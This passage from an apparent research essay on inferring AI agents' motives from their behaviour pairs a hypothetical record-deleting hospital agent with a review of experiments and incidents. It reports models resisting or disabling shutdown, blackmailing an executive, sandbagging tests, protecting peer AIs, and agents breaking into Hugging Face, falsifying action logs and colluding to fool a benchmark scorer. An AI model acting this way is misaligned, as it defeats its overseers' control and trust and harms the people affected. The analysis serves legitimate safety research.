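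Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients' risks accurately straight away, the doctor must have a good idea of how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof also shows how to recover this model from the agent's behaviour. An observer combines changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the mixtures at which the agent switches from one decision to another. The observer can then calculate the model's probabilities from these switching points. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

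This result makes it less plausible that a very adaptable agent is only following a routine, since its behaviour must contain a lot of information about consequences. But Richens and Everitt show how to recover an agent's beliefs from its behaviour when the observer already knows its objective, whereas the administrator knows neither its objective nor its beliefs.

To see why this matters, suppose the hospital agent values the space at 10. Let *b* be the probability it gives to the text file being right, and *L* the weight it gives to losing the records. The administrator tells the agent that another copy exists with probability *q*. The agent should delete the folder if:

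10 > (1 − *q*) × *b* × *L*

If the agent starts deleting the folder once *q* rises above 0.8, then *b* × *L* = 50. The agent may fully believe the file and give the records a weight of 50, or half believe it and give them a weight of 100. An observer can't tell from the switching point whether the agent doubts the warning or cares less about the records. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover this case, because it applies only to decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as a diagnosis. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

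*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far an observer can predict an agent in a situation where nobody has seen it act. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work for its current patients. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything observed so far. Under one, treatment A would help 20% of the new patients and treatment B 80%. Under the other, A would help 80% and B 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

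The evidence narrows the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. The range is wider if the AI measures health differently from the hospital. If the two measures agree for at least 90% of the patients the hospital counts as healthy, the range becomes −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer can't assume any connection between the two measures, the AI's past behaviour gives no information about what it will prefer.

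Bellot and colleagues also find that an observer can only estimate a range for how much harm the AI believes it is causing. They define harm by comparing what happens to a patient with what would have happened to the same patient after a different decision, and nobody can observe both. This makes it hard to infer oblique intent from behaviour alone, because oblique intent depends on the harm the agent expected.

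### Inverse planning

An observer who can't prove what an agent wants can still work out which explanations are more probable. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people infer goals by imagining how someone would plan if they had each possible goal, and comparing these plans with what the person does. They express this using Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

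P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, or how probable the goal seemed before the observer saw any actions. The term before it requires an assumption about how rational the agent is. Baker and colleagues use the same soft-maximum rule as MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness. Under this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), so a higher β means the agent makes fewer mistakes.

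In one experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move through a maze containing three possible goals. The animation stopped before the circle reached a goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings closely matched those of a model that used this rule and allowed the circle to change its goal occasionally.

Participants also considered what the circle had not done. Some mazes had a gap in the wall that gave a short cut to one of the goals. If the circle went round the wall instead, participants thought it less likely to be heading for that goal. By the same reasoning, a deletion is stronger evidence that the hospital agent accepted the loss if the agent had an easy way to ask about the folder and didn't use it.

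The model in this experiment assumes that the agent can see its whole environment, so it can't represent an agent that misses a warning. Baker and colleagues outline a broader version in which the observer infers the agent's beliefs and goals together, and this version is necessary for the hospital case.

### A calculation for the hospital agent

Suppose the administrator considers four explanations for the deletion: the agent accepted the harm, did not register the warning, did not believe it, or would normally have avoided the harm but made a mistake.

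The soft-maximum rule can supply the probability that each kind of agent continues. With two options, it becomes:

P(delete) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δ))

Here Δ is how much better the agent considers deleting the folder than stopping. With β = 2, an agent that accepts the harm (Δ = 1.1) continues 90% of the time, and one that would avoid it (Δ = −1.95) continues 2% of the time, so continuing is 45 times as likely for the first agent as for the second. If the agents were more erratic (β = 0.5), the probabilities would be 63% and 27%, and continuing would be much weaker evidence that an agent accepts the harm.

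The administrator then receives three pieces of evidence. First, the agent starts deleting the folder after reading the text file. Second, its chain of thought correctly restates the warning. Third, when the deletion is half finished, the records department proves that no other copy exists, and the agent deletes the rest. The table gives the prior for each explanation and the probability of each piece of evidence if that explanation is true. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real agent.

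| Explanation | Prior | Continues | Restates the warning | Continues after proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the harm | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Did not register the warning | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Disbelieved the warning | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Would avoid the harm | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

An agent that disbelieves the warning is more likely to write down its doubts than to restate the warning as fact, and it will usually stop once it sees proof. An agent that would avoid the harm but has already started the deletion probably wasn't thinking about the warning, so it is also unlikely to restate the warning.

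To update the probabilities, the administrator multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence and divides by the total. For the first piece of evidence, the products are 0.09, 0.135, 0.12 and 0.012, which add up to 0.357. The probability that the agent accepts the harm is therefore 0.09/0.357, or about 0.25. Repeating the calculation for the other evidence gives these results:

| Explanation | After it continues | After it restates the warning | After it continues despite proof |
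|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the harm | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Did not register the warning | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Disbelieved the warning | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Would avoid the harm | 0.03 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

An agent that continues after the warning is very unlikely to be one that would normally avoid the harm. But it is still more likely to have missed or disbelieved the warning than to have accepted the harm. If it continues after the warning is repeated, that nearly rules out its having missed the warning, and continuing despite proof nearly rules out disbelief.

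### Why repeating the warning adds little

Showing the agent the same text file again would not help the administrator tell whether it accepts the harm or doesn't register the warning. Either kind of agent continues 90% of the time, so another deletion would leave the odds between the two explanations at two to three, as they were before the first deletion.

If the agent continues after ten identical warnings, and we treat these as independent evidence, the probability that it accepts the harm rises from 0.25 to only about 0.34. It could never exceed 0.40, however many times the agent continued. One correct restatement of the warning is far more informative than any number of repeated warnings, because the agent is 35 times as likely to restate the warning if it accepts the harm as if it never registered the warning.

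Repeated trials are also not independent, and an observer who treats them as independent can become far too confident. Within one session, the agent's earlier decision to continue is part of its input when it decides again. In separate sessions, copies of the same model receive the same words through the same harness, so whatever misled one copy may mislead the others.

Suppose an agent that would avoid the harm has a 2% chance of continuing by mistake in each of three trials. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it continues in all three is 1 in 125,000. But if the 2% is instead the chance that the harness cuts off the end of the text file, which would mislead the agent in every trial, the chance that it continues in all three is 2%.

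After one deletion, the odds that the agent accepts the harm rather than avoids it are 7.5 to 1. After three, they are about 15,000 to 1 if the trials are independent, but still 7.5 to 1 if each kind of agent does the same thing in every trial. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that models like the soft-maximum rule treat mistakes as random, so an observer using one can interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

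Varying the trials reduces this problem. The administrator could reword the warning, send it through another channel or put it in a different folder. A fault in how the harness displays one text file is unlikely to affect all of these versions.

### What the result depends on

The final figure of 0.92 depends heavily on the priors. If the administrator had lowered the starting probability that the agent accepts the harm from 0.10 to 0.01, and moved the difference to the agent that would avoid it, the same evidence would give a final probability of about 0.54. Experiments on the same model can help set the priors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one DeepSeek model with reasoning switched off hardly ever mentioned the decisive fact in its harmful runs, while a later build with reasoning on usually did. An administrator should therefore start with a much higher probability of a missed warning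 for the model with reasoning off.

The calculation also compares only the explanations on the list, which leaves out an agent that repeats a routine. Such an agent might restate the warning and continue just as often as one that accepts the harm. If the administrator gives this explanation a prior of 0.05, subtracted from the prior that the agent would avoid the harm, the final probability that the agent accepts the harm falls from 0.92 to 0.63, and the probability that it is repeating a routine is 0.32. More warnings and restatements would not change the two-to-one odds between these explanations. To distinguish them, the administrator could run the devaluation test on new copies of the agent.

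## What controlled experiments show

For the calculation, the administrator needs to know how often different kinds of agent continue after a warning, and can't learn this from one deletion. Researchers estimate these rates by running many copies of a model in an artificial workplace and changing one feature at a time. Most of these experiments are meant to find out why models act against their instructions. A model may do so as a strategy for achieving some objective, or because its instructions left it unsure what to do.

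### Twelve factors in eleven workplaces

In *Propensity Inference*, the largest of these experiments, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) from UK AISI built 11 simulated workplaces that each give a model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour. In one, the model sorts a company's messages for its chief executive and can bury a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can discard an alert about an AI system copying itself out of the company. The researchers registered their questions in advance and included the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues had found missing from earlier work. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

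In each run, the researchers set as many as 12 factors at random, each independently of the others. They call six of these factors strategic because those six affect how much a model with goals of its own would gain from misbehaving.

| Strategic factor | What changes | Non-strategic factor | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Prohibition | Whether the prompt forbids actions people wouldn't want |
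| Goal conflict | Whether people's aims clash with the model's | Independence | Whether the model should act alone or consult people |
| Threat | Whether the company plans to replace or restrict the model | Reasoning instruction | How the model should think about the task |
| Oversight | Whether someone will review its actions | Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date | When the scenario takes place |
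| Privacy | Whether people can read its reasoning | Tag | The label the model puts around its reasoning |

To measure each factor's effect, they fitted a logistic model to the results:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*F*<sub>1</sub>) − … − *c*<sub>12</sub>(*F*<sub>12</sub>)))

*F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>12</sub> are the settings of the factors in a run, and each *c* is the effect of that setting. The number *b* is how readily a particular model misbehaves in a particular workplace to begin with. The formula treats effects as changes in the odds. Increases from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, so they count as equally large.

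UK AISI reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. An increase of this size would raise the rate at which the hospital agent deletes the folder from 10% of runs to about 14%, or from 50% to 60%. When either factor had a clear effect on one model in one workplace, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time.

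Explicit prohibitions and instructions about acting independently were also among the four strongest influences. The mildest prohibition was against doing anything the user wouldn't want, and the most detailed one listed specific acts, including deception and sabotage. Järviniemi and colleagues class prohibitions as non-strategic because a prohibition doesn't change what a model would gain by misbehaving.

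### The even split

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the logistic model's predictions. Let *A*′ be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, *B*′ the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and *C*′ the improvement from all 12:

strategic share = (*A*′ − *B*′ + *C*′) / 2*C*′

For example, suppose these improvements are 60, 50 and 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 if added first and 50 if added second. The average is 55, so their share is 55%.

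Across the 17 models with enough data, the strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained. For most models, that share was between 30% and 70%. More capable models were no more or less strategic overall by this measure.

This doesn't mean that half of the misbehaviour was strategic, because the share depends on which factors the researchers chose. UK AISI acknowledges that other factors might have produced a different split. The categories are also doubtful, since a model whose objective is to please its user would respond to a prohibition, and a model that reacts to dramatic stories would respond to a goal conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their division as a judgement call. They think settling which factors are strategic would require an account of how a model makes decisions, which they don't have.

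Efficacy is the factor closest to the formal tests of intent, because it changes whether the action would achieve anything. In one workplace scenario, a user asks the model to send a colleague an email. In some runs, the user's calendar shows that the two will meet later that day, so the colleague will get the information even without the email. A model whose aim is to keep the colleague uninformed has less reason to withhold the email in these runs.

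Efficacy had only small effects. The researchers see this as some evidence that models respond less to the consequences of misbehaving than to whatever stands out in the story. Efficacy also did not matter significantly more when the model had a stated goal or when nobody was reviewing its work. But a calendar entry is easy to overlook, whereas the goal conflicts often ran to several paragraphs. The researchers did not systematically check what the models believed, so some models may not have realized that their action was pointless.

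### When asking a question counts as misbehaviour

More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, which might suggest that they increasingly put their own goals first. Much of this trend came from the workplace where a director asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips before the company places the order. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the director to confirm first when there was. The researchers counted asking as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent.

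In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the director's request with an instruction to be wary of actions that could harm the company. It also notices that buying the other chips would lead the company to retire an AI product called Beam. Most of its reasoning is about which instruction takes priority and whether it is entitled to question a senior manager. An observer who knew only that Beam was at risk and that the email was never sent might have inferred self-preservation.

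Other failures look like carelessness. In one workplace scenario, a model reviews transcripts from copies of itself for cheating and recommends whether to deploy them. Many models did not read all the transcripts. Llama 3.3 70B recommended deployment despite the cheating in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, but we can infer very little from this about whether it wanted to protect its copies.

Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four workplaces where the behaviour was most open to innocent explanations. For the more capable half of the models, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly, and strategic factors explained less of their behaviour. The overall results for the less capable half hardly changed.

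UK AISI's summary draws a stronger conclusion than its researchers' paper. The summary says the results support the claim that earlier one-off cases partly reflected genuine misalignment, while the paper says its observations give no direct evidence on such deeper questions. The paper's position is easier to defend because, as the summary acknowledges, a goal conflict might increase misbehaviour just by drawing attention to the opportunity for it.

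### Searching for misbehaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour when they first built their workplaces. They had to revise the scenarios until some appeared, and this kind of search can produce a false result through what they call circular analysis.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hospital agent deletes records to protect itself. She writes a scenario in which the records could get the agent shut down, but the agent doesn't delete them. She rewrites the scenario a dozen times until it does. Then she removes the threat of shutdown, and the deletions become rarer. The threat may not have caused them, though. She chose that version because the agent deleted records with the threat in place, so almost any change might have made the deletions rarer.

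To reduce this problem, the researchers tested each revision on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models, so a revision had to increase misbehaviour in general, not only when the model was under threat. This protected only partly against the problem, because the researchers deliberately included goal conflict in 75% of runs and a threat of replacement in 50%. Random testing also can't make the scenarios typical of ordinary work. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 21% of all runs, but the scenarios were built to provoke it, so that figure is weak evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere.

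### The shutdown dispute

Experiments on shutdown resistance are closer to the hospital case, because the model receives an explicit warning while it is working. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked 13 models to solve maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by disabling the script.

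*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions explained that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

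Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar setup in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions and counted a trial as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately after the shutdown message.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
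| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The strict measure also counts a model as noncompliant if it looks at its files or tries to submit its answers early, so Gemini, with 7% in the first row, did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all of the other 93% of runs.

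When Gemini had been told to comply and didn't, its reasoning always included references to finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up a key will end the game. A player might reasonably think the announcement was part of the puzzle.

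The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive does. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the researchers' prompts, even in the researchers' version of the test. They take this as further evidence that behaviour in this setting depends heavily on wording, but allow that models may have a mild preference for staying on.

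The two groups disagree less than this suggests. A member of Palisade has said that the group never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that both sides attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task. The last row of the table supports this, because the resistance disappears once the model has submitted its answers and shutdown no longer threatens the task. By the logic of Ward and colleagues' test, a model that disabled the script did so to finish the task.

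Ambiguity and intent can therefore both be part of the explanation. A model may be unsure whether the task or the shutdown takes priority, decide in favour of the task, and then disable the script on purpose. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* argues that this is exactly the reasoning people worry about, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the agent off. The DeepMind side replies that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because another line in the prompt can override it. But someone has to think of writing that line, and the hospital administrator hadn't told the agent what to do if the largest folder contained the only copy of something.

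Thorstad thinks the Palisade results provide little evidence about catastrophic risks. They come from a single task in which nobody could get hurt, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He is right that this is a narrow basis for predicting disasters. But 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter for an agent that people use millions of times.

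### Blackmail after a prohibition

Clear instructions were less effective in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests (2025). As in Gurnee and colleagues' later experiment, a model could try to stop its shutdown by threatening to reveal an executive's affair, and several models did. Other scenarios gave them a chance to let someone die. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, explicit safety warnings in the prompt did not eliminate either kind of harm. Anthropic concluded that instructions don't reliably prevent such behaviour.

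Blackmail after an explicit prohibition is better evidence of intent than resistance to shutdown under vague instructions, because it is harder to attribute to unclear limits. The threat also makes sense mainly as a way to stop the shutdown, so the harm to the executive is hard to dismiss as a side effect. The model could still be playing a role, because a secret affair and a five o'clock deadline are familiar elements of a thriller.

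The prohibition doesn't show why the model tried to stop the shutdown. To find out, Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage quoted by a commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Others doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities or distrusted the executive because of the affair. A few called self-preservation critical, and some invented rules that permitted it. Anthropic suspected that a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup led to the blackmail.

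A model that doubted what it was told about the replacement's priorities disbelieved a fact the experiment was meant to establish. The hospital agent might also disbelieve the text file, because changing what a model reads does not necessarily change what it believes.

### The dispute over deliberate underperformance

The most detailed argument about confusion and motive concerns models that fail a test on purpose. In the experiment, a model taking a maths test finds a document stating that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, its developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes gave wrong answers deliberately.

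One team investigated the behaviour as practice for "model incrimination", their term for building a case for or against a model that has done something suspicious. They first reversed the rule so that a low score would trigger the consequences. R1 then scored below 50% in only 5 of 432 runs, which shows that it could do the arithmetic. Its reasoning in the original version suggested that it was often unsure what the user wanted. The prompt said the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and the document said a high score would prevent deployment, so R1 sometimes inferred that it was supposed to do badly.

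The team tested this explanation with two edits to the prompt. The first removed the sentence about deployment, made the document longer and marked the section on consequences as a comment for developers. The second moved that section into a log of changes, with a note saying that the developers had removed it so that models wouldn't see it during the test, but that the consequences still applied. The edits kept the incentive to fail the test on purpose but weakened the evidence that anyone wanted R1 to do so. Deliberate failures largely disappeared, and the edits also worked on o3.

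A simpler edit, which added that the team wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, had less effect. R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs. In one of them, it repeated the new sentence and then decided to answer five questions correctly and five incorrectly so that it would be deployed. The team thinks the edit failed to clear up the confusion. But in that run R1 correctly stated what the user wanted and then did something else, which fits a motive at least as well as it fits confusion.

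Bronson Schoen, who had studied o3's underperformance in earlier research, objected to the team's conclusion that confusion explained nearly all of it. He and his colleagues had kept the test the same and varied the consequence of a high score. If o3 had simply misread what the user wanted, it should also have underperformed when the consequence was unrelated to its deployment or abilities, but it did not.

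The team replied that the prompt and the document contradicted each other only when the consequence concerned deployment, so confusion could still explain the difference. Schoen then produced results for prompts that never mentioned wanting to deploy the model, with 200 runs per condition. With many of these prompts, o3 still underperformed when a high score would mean losing deployment or knowledge. It showed no statistically significant underperformance with the unrelated consequences. The team accepted that this answered their objection.

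The team withdrew the strong wording of their conclusion about o3, but they remained confident about R1 and thought Schoen's consequence tests were worth trying on it. Schoen agreed that o3's behaviour in the team's version of the test was consistent with confusion. He was claiming only that confusion didn't explain all of o3's underperformance, and that some of it came from avoiding the consequences. The two sides still disagreed about how much the targeted edits had shown.

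### Telling confusion from motive

Some edits in these disputes are less useful than others because they would stop both a model that has misunderstood its instructions and one that understands them but is acting to avoid a consequence. The table shows how each kind of edit should affect each of these models.

| Edit | Confused model | Model avoiding a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify what the user wants, keep the consequence | Stops | Continues |
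| Keep the instructions, replace the consequence with an irrelevant one | Continues | Stops |
| Keep the instructions, make the action useless | Continues | Stops |
| Order the model to stop | Stops | Stops if it gives the order more weight |

An order to stop is the least informative because it both clarifies what the user wants and gives the model a stronger reason to comply. The successful instructions in the shutdown experiments have this weakness. They stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, which would also stop a model that had understood the original instructions but gave the task higher priority. Scheduling the shutdown after the task avoids this problem because it removes the conflict without adding an order.

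Even an edit that removes a behaviour may not reveal its cause, because a behaviour can have several necessary conditions. Suppose o3 fails the test on purpose only if it wants to be deployed and can tell itself that the user wouldn't mind. Clarifying what the user wants would stop the deliberate failures but not the desire to be deployed, which might lead to misbehaviour in another task with a different excuse. Schoen has a similar worry. He thinks models often reason their way to a convenient reading of their instructions, and that someone can almost always find edits that make misbehaviour go away.

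If researchers try dozens of edits and report the one that works, they repeat the circular analysis that Järviniemi and colleagues warn about, but in the model's favour. The incrimination team partly addressed this by designing their edits for R1, avoiding telling the model how to behave, and applying the same edits to o3 unchanged.

An edit can also change more than the researcher meant it to. In another of the team's experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, and it read the answer from a file in 76.8% of runs. When the team presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation, the rate fell to 56.5%. But the new wording also led the model to look for a hidden trick, as players do in hacking competitions, and this probably encouraged it to open the file. The drop of about 20 points may therefore understate the effect of the serious setting.

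The opposite mistake is to dismiss a cause because removing it changes little. The team also asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose product helped a client track an ethnic minority, and the model often added a warning to investors. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warning rate only from 65% to 59%. Once the team had also removed most of the model's other reasons for concern, the same move reduced the rate from 19% to 3%, because those stronger reasons were no longer hiding the country's effect.

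Experiments are therefore most informative when they both clarify the instructions and change the consequence. If the hospital agent stops once the administrator confirms that the text file is accurate, but continues when the file describes the loss of something worthless, doubt about the warning is a good explanation for the original deletion. If it continues after the confirmation but stops when deleting the folder would not free any space, it was probably trying to free space.

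### Later models

The 23 models in the propensity study date from 2025 or earlier, but they include successors to the Claude models that Anthropic originally tested. Three of the study's workplaces adapt Anthropic's scenarios. In one, where the model handles company email, Claude Opus 4 acted against its users in 71% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 6%. In another, where the model could leak confidential material, the rate was 44% for Opus 4 and zero for all three Claude 4.5 models, in more than 3,000 runs. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved in either workplace.

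These improvements are hard to interpret because the newer Claude models often suspected they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 voiced this suspicion in 69% of the transcripts they checked from the first workplace, but only 16% from the second, so openly stated suspicion can't explain its clean record in the second. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to good behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 suspected a test in 96% of the transcripts from the first workplace and still acted against its users in 89% of runs. It may have treated the scenario as fiction, in which case its actions are weak evidence of what it would do to a real company.

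Newer experiments have also tried to rule out strongly worded tasks as the cause. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests by Dawn Song's team in which models could protect another AI system from shutdown. Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, which companies' prompts rarely do. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such language. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the other system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together. Emphasis on a goal can't explain this result, but the model might still have inferred from the friendly history that the scenario called for protecting its partner, which a high rate alone doesn't rule out.

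*ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models with six kinds of shutdown request and recorded the reasons they gave for continuing. When the request cited an emergency in a live system, models that refused usually doubted that it was authentic. When the shutdown was scheduled, they usually put the task first. On a set of programming problems, refusals were most common when the request cited a limited budget for text. Kimi apparently read one such request as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

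In another run, Kimi checked that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because its finished work was "complete and unsubmitted". Doubt about the shutdown request can't explain the delay, but Kimi may have thought a short one would do no harm. In November 2026, the security company Irregular found that agents with limited safeguards usually went on to obtain restricted data despite notices asking them not to, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*.

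## What motives can be attributed in real incidents

Investigators can't rerun a real incident with a different warning or consequence, as researchers can with an experiment. They have to work from the transcripts, the damage and whatever else the company will share. They can still ask what warning the agent received, whether it registered the warning, what else could explain its conduct, and which motive the evidence supports. In two of the most serious cases of 2026, the companies' first explanations of motive turned out to be partly wrong.

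### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI initially reported that they did this to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

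OpenAI later shared transcripts with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

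The scorer mattered to the agents because many of them had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the vulnerability. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its flag this way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of earlier runs at Hugging Face would show how it made its decisions.

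This sequence comes close to Ward and colleagues' test of intent. The agents already had the flags, so they had no reason to attack Hugging Face unless they wanted something else from it. Some may still have wanted solutions, because a genuine one would have shown them how to get the flag in the approved way. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or runs as the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI's first account therefore described a real motive, though probably not the main one.

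The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not read transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed might have concluded that they didn't care about their scores.

### What the agents knew about the rules

The agents' instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability and included a claim that they would fail if they used any other approach. The instructions set this prohibition and penalty in advance but contained no information about harm to anyone.

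Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often noted that they, or other agents, were doing something unintended. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". The researchers found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task. The check covered a small share of the transcripts, but the findings make it unlikely that the agents simply misread their instructions.

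Many agents may have treated the prohibition as a scoring rule, since they put so much effort into hiding violations from the scorer. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries in small tests. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to trick the automatic scorer. The agents reasoned little about deceiving people, although a few gave harmless-looking descriptions to malicious material they placed on Hugging Face. The evidence for direct intent to deceive the scorer is therefore strong, but it is much weaker for intent to deceive people.

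### The influence of other agents

After an agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. One possible explanation is that news of the attack working would attract an agent that cared only about its own score. Seeing hundreds of others take part may also have made the attack seem acceptable. Some agents were following assignments, which the labelling model found among the reasons of 25 of the 100 agents. It found a wish to help other agents among the reasons of 21.

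An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases. If so, some agents may have responded to requests from their peers much as they would to requests from a user. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this because their inquiry did not cover the behaviour's origins in training. They noticed that agents often took an open role in the attack without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something interesting.

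Wijk and colleagues see stronger evidence of concern for peers in experiments in which an agent would risk its own result so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run this way. It agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" because it had already seen its flag and thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway. The agent that had first proposed such experiments still expected to pass. It cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting, after estimating that the risk to its result outweighed the benefit.

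Both decisions fit an agent that puts its own score first and its peers' success second. A sacrifice by an agent with nothing left to lose shows only that it gives some weight to its peers' success. But these are two cases from more than a thousand, and the researchers describe others in which agents gave up more.

One agent's situation resembled the broken-link test for habits. The agent, which coordinated much of the work on the scorer, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the program it was supposed to attack, and it sent other agents to check. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, whereas an agent repeating a routine would have carried on. The attack as a whole also slowed down on July 12, but many runs had ended at the same moment, probably because some outside process stopped them. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence of the other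 agents' motives.

### Agents that held back

One agent declined to take part after noticing that someone, probably another agent, had uploaded data to Hugging Face that it concluded was malicious. The agents in the attack had all started with ExploitGym tasks, but the task alone did not make joining inevitable. This agent described the attack as another agent's wrongdoing, while most newcomers saw a shared project with roles to fill. To test whether that description affected its decision, researchers could show new copies of the agent messages that differ only in how they present the attack.

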